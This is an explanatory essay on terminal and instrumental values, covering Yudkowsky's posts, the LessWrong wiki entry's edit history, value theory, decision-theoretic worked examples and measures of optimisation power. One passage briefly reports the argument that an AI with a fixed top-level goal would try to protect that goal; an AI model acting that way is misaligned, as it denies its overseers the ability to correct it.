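# Terminal Values as the Endpoint an Optimisation Process Steers Toward

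## Means, ends and optimisation processes

In decision theory and writing about artificial intelligence, a terminal value is something a system values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it values only because of what it should lead to. On one view, a system's terminal value is the endpoint it steers the world toward, meaning the set or ranking of outcomes toward which it moves things, whether or not it represents any intermediate goals. "Steering" here does not imply intention. The standard examples are AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, and natural selection, which has no mind. Most people instead picture both kinds of value as items in a mind, where an agent has an end, works out the steps that lead there, and wants the steps for the sake of the end. Humans do form instrumental values in order to plan, and they sometimes go on holding them as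 ends.

### Means and ends

The ordinary distinction between means and ends is easiest to see when a plan fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, imagines someone who wants chocolate and knows that a supermarket a mile's drive away has some. They need keys to open the car door, get in and drive there, so they put their keys in their pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. They no longer need the keys, so they take them out of their pocket and order a chocolate pizza instead.

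Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human rationality, observes that people rarely lose track of means and ends while carrying out a plan, but often get confused when they talk about goals in the abstract. He adds that English adds to the confusion by using the same verb for both. A brother "wants" his sister to survive, which is the end, and "wants" to give her penicillin, which is the means.

Yudkowsky first defines instrumental values as desirable only if they are expected to have certain consequences, and terminal values as desirable without any such condition. He wants his sister to have penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia, and he would fight to keep it from her if he expected it to harm her. He also wants her to live, but not for the sake of any further consequence. Yet he would not save her if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so this wish also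 depends on consequences and is not terminal under his definition. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that this result is wrong.

He fixes this by assigning value to whole outcomes, so that the sister's recovery and the black hole are valued together. A page in the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts his posts, instead defines a terminal value as one that a person can assess at a single event, or over a stretch of history up to some point, regardless of what happens later. Instrumental value depends on an event's future. According to the page, adding up all the instrumental values in a chain of events gives a meaningless total, because it may count the same good several times. For example, if getting the keys, opening the car door and driving all matter only because they lead to one bar of chocolate, adding their values counts that bar more than once.

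In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. If getting chocolate has a utility of 1, going without has a utility of 0, and the drive succeeds nine times in ten, then the drive has an expected utility of 0.9. The radio report cuts that figure to 0 and makes the keys useless, but the utility of chocolate stays at 1. New information can change every instrumental value an agent has without changing its utility function.

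Every example so far has involved a person, but the endpoint view can leave people out by using the concept of an optimisation process. This is any process that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would be unlikely to arise by chance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a car, so chance would be very unlikely to produce one. Human designers can produce such outcomes, and so can natural selection, which produced rabbits without a plan, by selectively retaining chance mutations over a few billion years.

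### Three things called a terminal value

Writers apply the phrase "terminal value" to people, to designed agents and to mindless processes, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

A person's terminal values are whatever that person wants for its own sake. Calling something a terminal value is therefore a claim about psychology, which is hard to check. Yudkowsky thinks that people probably do not store the history of how their values arose. He writes that asking "would you still do this if it did not lead to that?" can often trace a value back to its source, but that such dilemmas can mislead and the whole reconstruction is prone to error.

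For a designed agent, the phrase refers to the function at the top of the design. One example is AIXI, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes as an agent that holds probabilities over all computable environments and chooses its actions to maximise expected future discounted reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also concerns designed agents. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, summarises it as the claim that the final goals and intelligence levels of artificial agents are independent. Identifying a designed agent's function takes much less reconstruction, because anyone with the specification can read the function there, even if the agent never runs.

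A process that wants nothing has a "terminal value" only in the sense that an observer attributes an endpoint to it. The observer has no specification to read, so the evidence for that endpoint is what the process brings about, or would bring about under other conditions.

The endpoint view treats the endpoint attributed to a system as the general case. Wants, written-down functions and natural selection are then three of the ways a system may come to have an endpoint. This makes the view attractively simple, but it also creates most of the risk, because the word "value" carries associations from its original use in talking about people.

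### Valued as an end, or valuable in itself

Many writers treat "terminal value" and "intrinsic value" as synonyms. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that this kind of usage conflates two distinctions. The first is between valuing something as an end (final value) and valuing it as a means (instrumental value). The second is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from another source.

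An ordinary object can be valued for its own sake because of something other than its internal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake because of the role it plays in someone's life. It also gives Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. If the pen is worth having for its own sake, that is because of its history, and a physically identical pen without that history would not be a substitute. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, note that moral philosophers had traditionally equated valuing something for its own sake with valuing it for its internal properties.

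In the endpoint view, "terminal value" means final value. Calling an endpoint a terminal value does not imply that it is good, in itself or otherwise. If natural selection steers toward the spread of certain genes, we can't infer from this whether their spread is worth anything.

Rae Langton's amendment to Korsgaard's scheme bears on the view more directly than the scheme itself. Korsgaard treats instrumental value as entirely a matter of how people value things. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), Langton objects that penicillin had instrumental value, through its effects, for millennia before anybody discovered its powers, and would have had it even if nobody had ever discovered them. So something can be a means without anyone valuing it as a means.

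This helps a defender of the endpoint view, who needs to separate a waypoint (an intermediate state that a process passes through) from a subgoal (a waypoint that a system represents and plans toward). Langton's penicillin example shows that something can be a means in the causal sense through its effects alone, even with no valuer. It is much less clear that something can be an end without a valuer. On Korsgaard's account, an end is something that someone values for its own sake, and a process with no attitudes has nothing that plainly plays the role of valuing. The endpoint view proposes that steering plays that role.

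### From the 2007 post to the wiki entry

Yudkowsky's post of November 2007 already contains half of this idea. In its simplest model of a decision, actions lead directly to outcomes, so there are no instrumental values and the agent has an end but no represented means. But the model still includes an explicit utility function. The post also describes a decision-maker as an engine that steers the future into certain regions, a description that remained in use longer than the model.

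In *Optimization*, dated 13 September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that one could judge a process against its "implicit or explicit preference ordering". The word "implicit" covers natural selection, which has no written ordering. He considered such orderings useful because they can help predict outcomes. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves or the final position on the board. By contrast, predicting where the balls will stop after a billiards shot usually requires following the collisions.

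Twelve days later, Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) described how he had reached the general idea. For years he had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, one with foresight and the other without it. A third case came from his then-unfinished science-fiction story about a physical effect that fixes an outcome in advance. If event C has to happen, then so does B, which leads to C, and so does A, which leads to B. From these three cases he generalised to "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

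The fictional device is probably the clearest illustration of an endpoint without subgoals. A and B occur only because C must, so they are waypoints to C, but nothing represents them or plans toward them.

Yudkowsky did not call C the device's terminal value, however. In the same post he described a goal as "a mentalistic object" and remarked that questions about goals, such as whether some are wiser than others or whether a system might revise its own, fail to translate to a thing that merely squeezes the future. That reads more like a proposal to replace talk of goals than to extend it to mindless processes. Readers disagreed about the scope of the idea from the start. One commenter, Roko, protested that his own mind was not an optimisation process of the kind described. Another replied that he would instead say that not every optimisation process deserves the name "mind".

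The extension did take place in the wiki that LessWrong shares with the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research. A user named JoshuaFox created the entry *Terminal Value*, and early versions give the example of a simple chess program that tries to maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead. According to the entry, maximising piece value is an instrumental value relative to the program's "terminal value of winning the game". The phrase later became "implicit terminal value", very likely on 3 December 2013. The AI Alignment Forum's revision log shows that JoshuaFox added nine characters to that part of the entry that day, the length of "implicit" and a space.

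A commenter on the 2007 post had suggested that a position is "terminal" for a chess program only in the sense that the program stops calculating there, and that since human life has no final position, perhaps people have only instrumental values. Another commenter replied that only wins, losses and draws are terminal for the chess-playing agent, and that a terminal value concerns what an agent prefers, not where its search stops. That reply is fair for an agent that prefers winning. But the wiki's program, as described, counts pieces, so calling winning its value, implicit or otherwise, relies on something other than the quantity it tries to maximise.

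The wiki entry also describes inclusive genetic fitness as "evolution's implicit goal", which is an organism's effect on the reproduction of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. Humans do not share that goal. They value things like friendship, curiosity and aesthetic pleasure, which once served fitness and have since become ends. The entry calls this "subgoal stomp", the replacement of a goal by one of its own subgoals.

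Other pages of the wiki show some unease about the wording. LessWrong's *Subgoal Stomp* treats evolution as an optimisation process but warns against considering it an agent. *Optimization*, a tag page on the mirror site GreaterWrong, says that a process "prefers" a state when some agent guides it there. It then credits natural selection with an "implicit preference" for better replicators, although no agent guides it, and only the word "implicit" marks the difference.

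Two edits in early 2014 narrowed the entry. On 19 January JoshuaFox specified that, for a future artificial general intelligence, "terminal value" generally means the top level of the system's own goal hierarchy. This excludes both goals that serve other goals inside the system and the purpose for which its makers built it. The chess program is not a general intelligence, but applying the same rule to it makes the example awkward. Its makers wanted it to win, but their purpose doesn't count, and the function in its code concerns pieces. The claim that winning is the program's own terminal value therefore rests only on the endpoint it steers toward, and a program that counts pieces three turns ahead will sometimes take a piece and lose the game.

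The larger change came on 27 March 2014, when a user named TheAncientGeek added about 370 characters. The edit note gives the purpose as separating the theoretical side of the subject from the factual side. TheAncientGeek wrote that the concept is "not usefully applicable" to all AIs, and that nobody knows how applicable it is to organic entities or whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. The passage on human values, which earlier versions had presented as fact, now begins with an "if". A copy of LessWrong's entry from April 2026 still has these caveats.

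They are worth taking seriously but are not authoritative, because a single wiki editor added them without argument or citation. The doubt about AI systems has a parallel in a later LessWrong discussion, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. A participant there grants that an agent which already has a fixed terminal goal at the top will try to protect that goal, but points out that this does not explain why such a structure would arise. Many AI systems may lack the kind of top-level function the wiki entry describes.

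How serious the caveats are for the endpoint view depends on which sense of "terminal value" they concern. An AI with no top-level function has no terminal value in the designed-agent sense, but on the endpoint view it has one if it steers toward anything. The same is true of organisms. The March edit left the sentence about evolution's implicit goal unhedged, so the entry now presents the aim of natural selection as settled and the aims of living people as an open question. That order of confidence is sensible on the endpoint view, but backwards to anyone who thinks values begin with someone who has them. The disagreement is over whether an endpoint without subgoals is enough for a terminal value.

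## A decision rule with no instrumental values

Yudkowsky could not make his English definitions work, so in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* he replaced them with a small decision system written like a computer program. In programming, a type is a category of data that limits what a program can do with it. Some languages keep whole numbers and decimals as separate types and never convert between them automatically. Yudkowsky wanted to keep terminal and instrumental values apart in the same way.

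His system has only four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function, and a conditional probability function, which gives the probability of each outcome given each action. In his example, the outcomes are that his sister survives pneumonia or dies of it, and the actions are to give her penicillin or withhold it. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0.

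| Action | Probability that she lives | Probability that she dies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Withhold penicillin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

To choose, the agent calculates the expected utility of each action a over the possible outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum for giving penicillin is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the sum for withholding it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The agent picks the action with the highest sum, so it gives the penicillin.

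Penicillin is a means here, but the system has no value for it, because the utility function covers only outcomes and a sister with penicillin in her blood is not one of them. The figure of 0.9 belongs to the act of giving the drug. There are no instrumental values because actions lead directly to outcomes, with no events in between. Yudkowsky also gives the example of throwing a rock to knock an apple off a branch. The model leaves out the rock's flight, its impact and the apple's fall, and goes directly from the throw to an apple on the ground. A single "action" can also stand for a whole sequence of steps, though the number of possible sequences soon becomes enormous.

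Since nothing comes after an outcome in this model, the outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, has the same requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade" is too vague to have a fixed utility, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". If it also matters whether a friend who loves lemonade is there, the outcome has to include that too.

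Yudkowsky accepts that computing the probabilities in the table requires a model of how events lead to other events. Such a model would normally trace what penicillin does to the bacteria and what the bacteria do to the patient. But an agent can represent an intermediate event to predict what follows from it, without aiming at that event. If it predicts forward from each action and compares only the final outcomes, it has no subgoals.

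### Utility and expected utility

In Yudkowsky's system, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and nothing converts expected utility into utility. The two are easy to confuse because both are real numbers, and in the penicillin example both lie between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky compares this confusion to treating wind speed and temperature as the same thing because both are numbers.

Yudkowsky uses this distinction against the claim that everyone is ultimately selfish. An imaginary philosopher argues that a mother who seems to care about her son's welfare really wants to believe that he is doing well, because that belief makes her happy. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which will not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others because she attached a feeling of importance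 to it. Yudkowsky answers with a mock error message in which the program has no way to construct a utility from an expected utility.

The philosopher's original claim was about utility. It implied that the mother ranks futures only by her own state of mind and would be indifferent between any two that felt the same to her. The truck is evidence against that. The philosopher then replies only that saving her son ranked highest among the actions open to her, which is a claim about expected utility. Any agent that follows the rule picks the highest-ranked action, whatever its utility function contains. This is as true of a mother who cares only about her son as of one who cares only about herself, so the reply cannot show that the mother is selfish.

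Yudkowsky also separates what a person imagines from what she wants. To decide, the mother has to imagine her son alive, but that doesn't mean the thing she wants is in her head. If she takes the action she expects to keep him alive, she steers toward a future in which he is alive. To steer toward a future in which she merely thinks he is alive, her utility function would have to give a high number to the thought itself. A mother with that utility function would be as satisfied by a convincing letter forged in her dead son's name as by his survival.

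The history of the word "utility" probably makes the philosopher's slide more tempting. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that until the early twentieth century people widely understood utility as a psychological quantity, often pleasure and the absence of pain. In that sense, a person who maximises utility is pursuing her own pleasure. Schwarz's chapter *Utility* instead uses the word for a measure of whatever the agent desires. He gives the example of a person whose abusive partner manipulates her into doing things that hurt or degrade her. If she strongly desires to please her partner, doing these things may have the highest expected utility for her even though it is against her own interests.

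### What the reply to the egoist leaves open

Yudkowsky's reply defeats one argument for universal selfishness, but it does not show that the mother is unselfish. The four-part system works with any utility function, including a selfish one. A commenter on the post used this to repair the philosopher's argument. In the repaired version, the mother expects grief and guilt to ruin the rest of her life if she lets her son die, and she would rather have no mental states than live that way. Suppose her death has a utility of 0 and a life of guilt has a utility of −1. Saving her son then has the higher expected utility, although her utility function takes no account of him. This version makes no type error, because it assigns utilities to outcomes.

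Both kinds of mother would jump in front of the truck, so only their behaviour in other situations distinguishes them. Suppose someone offered to erase every memory of the son and the accident. A mother who cared only about her own feelings would accept and stay on the pavement, while one who cared about her son would still push him clear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) discusses a similar case, in which a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save others. The egoist may say that the soldier could not have lived with the guilt of holding back. According to the entry, this may be true of some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it is true of all. The entry adds that the soldier's guilt may presuppose that he already wanted to do what he thought was right, and that desire is not about himself.

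The entry also explains, without mentioning types, what is wrong with "he did what he most wanted". If self-interest only means satisfying one's preferences, then all intentional action is self-interested and the egoist's theory is trivially true. A soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade would be no more selfish than the soldier who falls on it himself. Trivial truth does not help egoists, because they want a theory that observation could refute.

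The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues did test it by observation. They had found that people who feel more empathy help more, and they compared several selfish explanations of this with the hypothesis that empathy makes people want to help for the other person's sake. If people help to end their own unpleasant feeling, an easy way to escape the feeling should reduce helping, but it did not. Letting people believe their behaviour would be secret did not reduce helping either, which counts against fear of punishment by others as the motive. Nor did letting them believe that few others had volunteered, which should have made refusing feel less shameful. The entry considers these results strong evidence against egoism, though it allows that some subjects may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress.

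Like the memory-erasing offer in the case of the two mothers, experiments of this kind vary the circumstances to find out which outcome a person's behaviour tracks. The type distinction cannot replace that evidence, but it makes clear that the dispute is about outcomes.

Another commenter objected to focusing on outcomes at all, pointing out that people can judge whether an action should be done without evaluating any outcome. A soldier who says he acted from duty may mean that he judged his action this way. The four-part system cannot represent such a judgement unless the outcome includes the fact that he did his duty. But if outcomes can include facts about which action the agent chose, one can find a utility function to fit almost any conduct.

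### A decision theory without the distinction

Only some decision theories separate utility from expected utility. In Savage's theory, the agent's desires concern outcomes, and its beliefs concern states of the world that it can't control. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Utility therefore applies to outcomes and expected utility to acts, as in Yudkowsky's system.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker built their theory in the 1960s from a single set of propositions. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that this set can include "it rains" alongside "I will pick up the pen", so the agent's own actions have probabilities and desirabilities as other events do. One central condition is that the desirability of "A or B" lies between the desirability of A and that of B. For example, someone who prefers one museum to another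 should rank the prospect of visiting one or the other between the two.

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) points out that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework makes no distinction between utility and expected utility. Schwarz's chapter *Risk* uses Jeffrey's axiom to derive that an act's utility equals its expected utility. In the penicillin example, giving the drug amounts to making it true that the sister either takes it and lives or takes it and dies. The axiom sets the utility of that proposition at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its two parts, which is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. The act's expected utility is therefore its utility, and the conversion that Yudkowsky's program rejects is legitimate.

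Theorists disagree about which approach is better. A philosopher commenting on Yudkowsky's post welcomed the type distinction as an argument against colleagues who assign values to propositions, and held that only complete states of the world should have values. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, because an agent can judge an event without knowing how to evaluate an entire world. A reviewer of Demski's post found the framework interesting but the case for it weak, partly because Demski doesn't explain what language the propositions are in or how the agent revises their desirability after new observations.

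Yudkowsky's answer to the egoist still works in Jeffrey's theory, though the egoist's mistake is no longer a type error. An agent still trivially chooses what it finds most desirable, and whether the mother is selfish still depends on which propositions she finds desirable. The distinction between terminal and instrumental value is harder to maintain, because the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that any event, however detailed, can have further detail added to it. Every desirability is then an average over more detailed possibilities, and there is no final level of outcomes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had reached a similar view on different grounds, arguing that there are far too many slightly different outcomes to reason about, so everything people can reason about is instrumental.

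We can still distinguish means from ends by how their desirability responds to news. "I have the car keys" becomes less desirable when the agent learns that the chocolate is gone. A sufficiently detailed proposition would not change in desirability, because it would already settle everything the agent cares about. Such a proposition can serve as an outcome even if it leaves out details to which the agent is indifferent. On this account, the agent's preferences determine which propositions count as means and which as ends, and the theory doesn't need a separate type for each.

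### How instrumental values return

In Yudkowsky's system, instrumental values reappear when the agent represents the steps between an action and its outcome. Suppose some state B tends to lead to C however B comes about. An agent that wants C can then plan by first finding a B that leads to C, and then finding an action A that leads to B. B now has instrumental value because it leads to C.

The penicillin example can show where the new number comes from. Suppose that the drug works by clearing the infection, that the sister is certain to live if the infection clears, and that she has a 0.2 chance of living if it does not. With penicillin the infection has a 0.875 chance of clearing, and without it the chance is 0.125. The expected utilities come out as before:

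- Give penicillin: 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9
- Withhold penicillin: 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3

But unlike in the first version, the agent can now calculate that a cleared infection has an expected utility of 1 and an uncleared one 0.2, so clearing the infection is worth 0.8. The utility function still depends only on whether the sister lives, and the agent gets the 0.8 by combining that function with the probabilities. If a doctor proposes a second drug, the agent can compare the two drugs by their chances of clearing the infection, without working out again what a cleared infection does for the patient.

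This shortcut works only if a cleared infection leads to survival regardless of what cleared it. If the second drug clears the infection but also destroys the liver, then 0.8 is the wrong figure for that drug. Yudkowsky's example is a driver who must get into the car to reach the supermarket. Getting in usually leads to driving there, but nobody would get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. He calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details beneath it. When that happens, the agent should discard the stored value and calculate the actual expected utility.

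Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental value is purely an aid to efficient planning, and that an agent should drop it wherever the regularity fails. A commenter proposed that the brain uses a rougher version of the same method, in which it calculates the total value of an outcome once, stores the result as a "quasi-terminal value", and seldom recalculates it because doing so is slow.

The claim is about the values an agent computes and stores, so it is compatible with Langton's point that penicillin was a means to health before anyone discovered its powers. The drug causes recovery whether or not an agent uses that causal link as a shortcut.

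Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to agents with a single end. An agent that maximised only its inclusive genetic fitness would still eat, because starving would leave it with fewer descendants. People sometimes think it would also need a terminal value for eating, but drivers open car doors without any terminal value for opening them. This reasoning works only for an agent that can foresee the consequences of not eating.

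Instrumental values change with the agent's factual beliefs, as they did after the radio report about the chocolate, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose Yudkowsky came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia and that going without it was the cure, and so swapped the two rows of the original table. He would withhold the drug, believing his sister had a 0.9 chance of living, when her real chance was 0.3. An agent with false beliefs can thus bring about something other than what its utility function ranks highest.

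Disagreements between people can likewise be about facts or about ends. If one person says banning guns would reduce crime and another says it would increase crime, they agree that crime is bad and differ about the probabilities. But Yudkowsky doubts that arguments about female circumcision are really factual disputes about the best way to treat women fairly or make them happy.

### Reward and value

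Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has a standard notation for the same division. A reward function gives the reward the agent receives at each step. A value function gives the total future reward that it can expect from a state, with later rewards counting for less. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects the two:

V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

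s is the current state, a is an action, and s′ is a state the action may lead to. R is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. In words, the value of a state is the expected reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to.

For example, on the trip for chocolate, the agent goes from home to the car and then to the shop, where it receives a reward of 1 for taking the chocolate and the trip ends. No other step has a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The calculation runs backwards from the end. Being at the shop has a value of 1, being in the car has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and being at home has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

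| | Chocolate certain | Even chance of chocolate | Shop empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of being at home | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Value of being in the car | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Value of being at the shop | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward for taking chocolate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a rumour of an earthquake leads the agent to think the chocolate is half as likely to be there, all three values halve. If the agent learns that the shop is empty, they fall to 0. The reward function stays the same in both cases, and only P, the agent's estimate of what its actions lead to, changes.

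The equation also splits a state's value into a terminal part, the reward R, and an instrumental part, the discounted value of the next state. In the car, R is 0, so the whole 0.9 comes from what happens later. At the shop, the whole value of 1 comes from R.

An agent could make this trip without storing a value function. It could list every sequence of actions from home, add up the discounted rewards for each and follow the best one. It would take the same route as an agent that had stored the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1. On the endpoint view, the two agents have the same terminal value, even though only one has anything like a value for sitting in a car.

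The three values add up to 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71, although the trip offers only one reward of 1. The 0.9 in the car and the 0.81 at home are the values of that same chocolate from one and two steps away. LessWrong's wiki warns against this double-counting, as does *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI.

A planner that mistook these values for rewards, as a system that learns rewards from behaviour might, would also act strangely. Suppose it received 0.81 every time it was at home, 0.9 every time it was in the car and 1 on reaching the shop, where the trip would end. From home, the trip would be worth 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.43. Going back and forth between home and the car forever would be worth about 8.5, so the planner would do that instead of fetching the chocolate. Yudkowsky describes the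 human equivalent as someone who opens car doors all day, for fear of being stuck outside without a terminal value for opening them.

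## Measuring where a process steers

On the trip for chocolate, we knew the reward function from the start. Without a known reward function, an observer who wants to know where a process is heading has to propose an ordering of outcomes and check how high the actual outcome ranks. Since every process ends in some outcome, the observer also has to decide whether that rank is evidence of steering.

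### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives each outcome's probability if no optimisation were going on. Optimisation power is how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be under that baseline, measured in bits:

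optimisation power = log<sub>2</sub>(1 / P(an outcome at least as good))

Suppose there are 1,024 possible states, all equally likely under the baseline, and a process ends in the fourth best. Four states, including that one, are at least as good, so P is 4/1,024 and the score is log<sub>2</sub>(1,024/4) = 8 bits. The best state would score 10 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves P, so a score of 20 bits means P is about one in a million.

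The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the process, the ordering and the final state stay the same but the baseline puts half its probability on the top four states, P becomes 1/2 and the score falls to log<sub>2</sub>(2) = 1 bit.

Treating all states as equally likely still involves a choice, because someone has to decide what counts as one state. If we described each of the top four as 256 more detailed states, there would be 2,044 states in all, and 1,024 of them would be at least as good as the outcome. Weighting them equally would then give a score of about 1 bit.

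Yudkowsky intends the baseline to describe what would happen without optimisation, but this helps only if we already know what to leave out. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley scores high if the baseline treats every position in the valley as equally likely, and close to 0 if the baseline includes gravity. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the choice explicit with a "default distribution", which can represent what would happen if an agent did nothing or took some default action. This is a sensible baseline for an agent that could be switched off. A score in bits means little without a stated baseline, and two scores are comparable only if they share the same one.

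The ordering matters just as much. If we reverse it, the fourth-best state becomes the fourth worst, and its score drops from 8 bits to about 0.004. The formula measures how well a process does by an ordering that someone has to supply.

Several readers complained that the measure ignores difficulty. One commenter on *Measuring optimization power* compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In one, no two neighbouring bits may be the same, which leaves only two acceptable outputs and gives a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the bits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3. Far more outputs qualify, so the score is lower, even though writing a song is much harder than alternating ones and zeros. Yudkowsky replied that alternation looks easy only to someone who can see the short program that produces it. For someone trying random outputs on a tester that returned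 only "pass" or "fail", alternation would be the harder task.

In a comment on *Optimization*, the AI researcher Shane Legg pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space is very easy to find if the whole space slopes smoothly toward it. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. This AI can score barely 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and searches the universe to confirm that it is gone.

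These are good reasons not to treat the score as a measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky doesn't, and suggests dividing it by the resources used to get a closer measure. These reasons matter less to the endpoint view, which is about where a process goes, not how hard it was to get there. The score's dependence on a baseline and an ordering is a bigger problem, because an observer who chose both after seeing the outcome could give almost anything a high score.

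### When naming a goal shortens the description

A high score can count against optimisation. A commenter described a situation where any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that no optimiser was at work, although chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter argued that we should compare how probable the actual outcome is with an optimiser and without one.

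Yudkowsky gives a test for this in the same post, based on the minimum message length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. The principle favours the explanation that gives the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and the data described with its help. Viewing a process as an optimiser has predictive benefit only if stating what it steers toward, and how powerful it is, shortens the whole description of what happens.

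Suppose the process with 1,024 states ends in one of the top four every time we run it. Without mentioning a goal, we need 10 bits to report each result. If we first use 60 bits to describe the goal, we then need only 2 bits for each result, to report which of the four states came up.

| Number of runs | Reporting each result | Naming the goal first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 62 bits |
| 8 | 80 bits | 76 bits |
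| 30 | 300 bits | 120 bits |

Naming the goal makes the description longer for a single run, but shorter from the eighth run on. Comparing lengths this way also helps rule out goals invented after the fact. If someone looks at 30 coin flips and claims that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, specifying the goal takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips, so it doesn't shorten the description.

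Yudkowsky adds the condition that no description that leaves out optimisation is better. If a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so, and we gain nothing by adding that it wants to.

Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that it will win more easily than they can predict its moves. A different opening changes its replies but not the likely result. According to Yudkowsky, explaining a system by its goals works better than explaining it mechanically in just this kind of case, where we can disturb the system in ways whose intermediate effects we can't trace and still foresee a narrow final outcome.

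He acknowledges that this depends on what the observer knows. Someone with Deep Blue's code and enough computing power could calculate every move, and so predict the win, without treating winning as a goal. A sufficiently powerful mind could do the same with a human brain. This is awkward for the view that a system's terminal value is its endpoint, since what a system values presumably doesn't change when somebody reads its code. A defender could stipulate a standard observer with limited knowledge, but a better answer would identify something in the process itself that makes the shorter description work.

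### Recovery from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposes defining an optimising system as a physical system that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. He looks mainly at how the system recovers from disturbances, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is.

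His first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². The program still arrives at the right answer if someone overwrites x while it is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

The basin in this example is smaller than Flint says. He takes it to be every number the variable can hold, but in his code a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 100 overshoots by more at each step. The example still works for guesses reasonably close to the answer, and Flint accepts that every basin has an edge.

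A team building a house from a blueprint also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls and satellites do not qualify, because moving one ball mid-shot changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there.

A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimising system, though only weakly. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, but a barrier would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome the barrier too. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, because a small change to the robot's memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint treats this last possibility as a separate property called retargetability, where a microscopic change can give the system a different target. A microscopic change to the ball generally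 wouldn't do this.

Flint's account suits the endpoint view because it requires no represented goals, and a tree qualifies even though it has no separate optimiser and object being optimised. An observer can also test for steering by disturbing the process and seeing whether it comes back, which gives better evidence than one improbable result. But a ball in a valley also qualifies, so someone who used the account to define terminal values would have to accept that the ball has one or add a further condition. Flint doesn't face this problem, because he treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimising systems.

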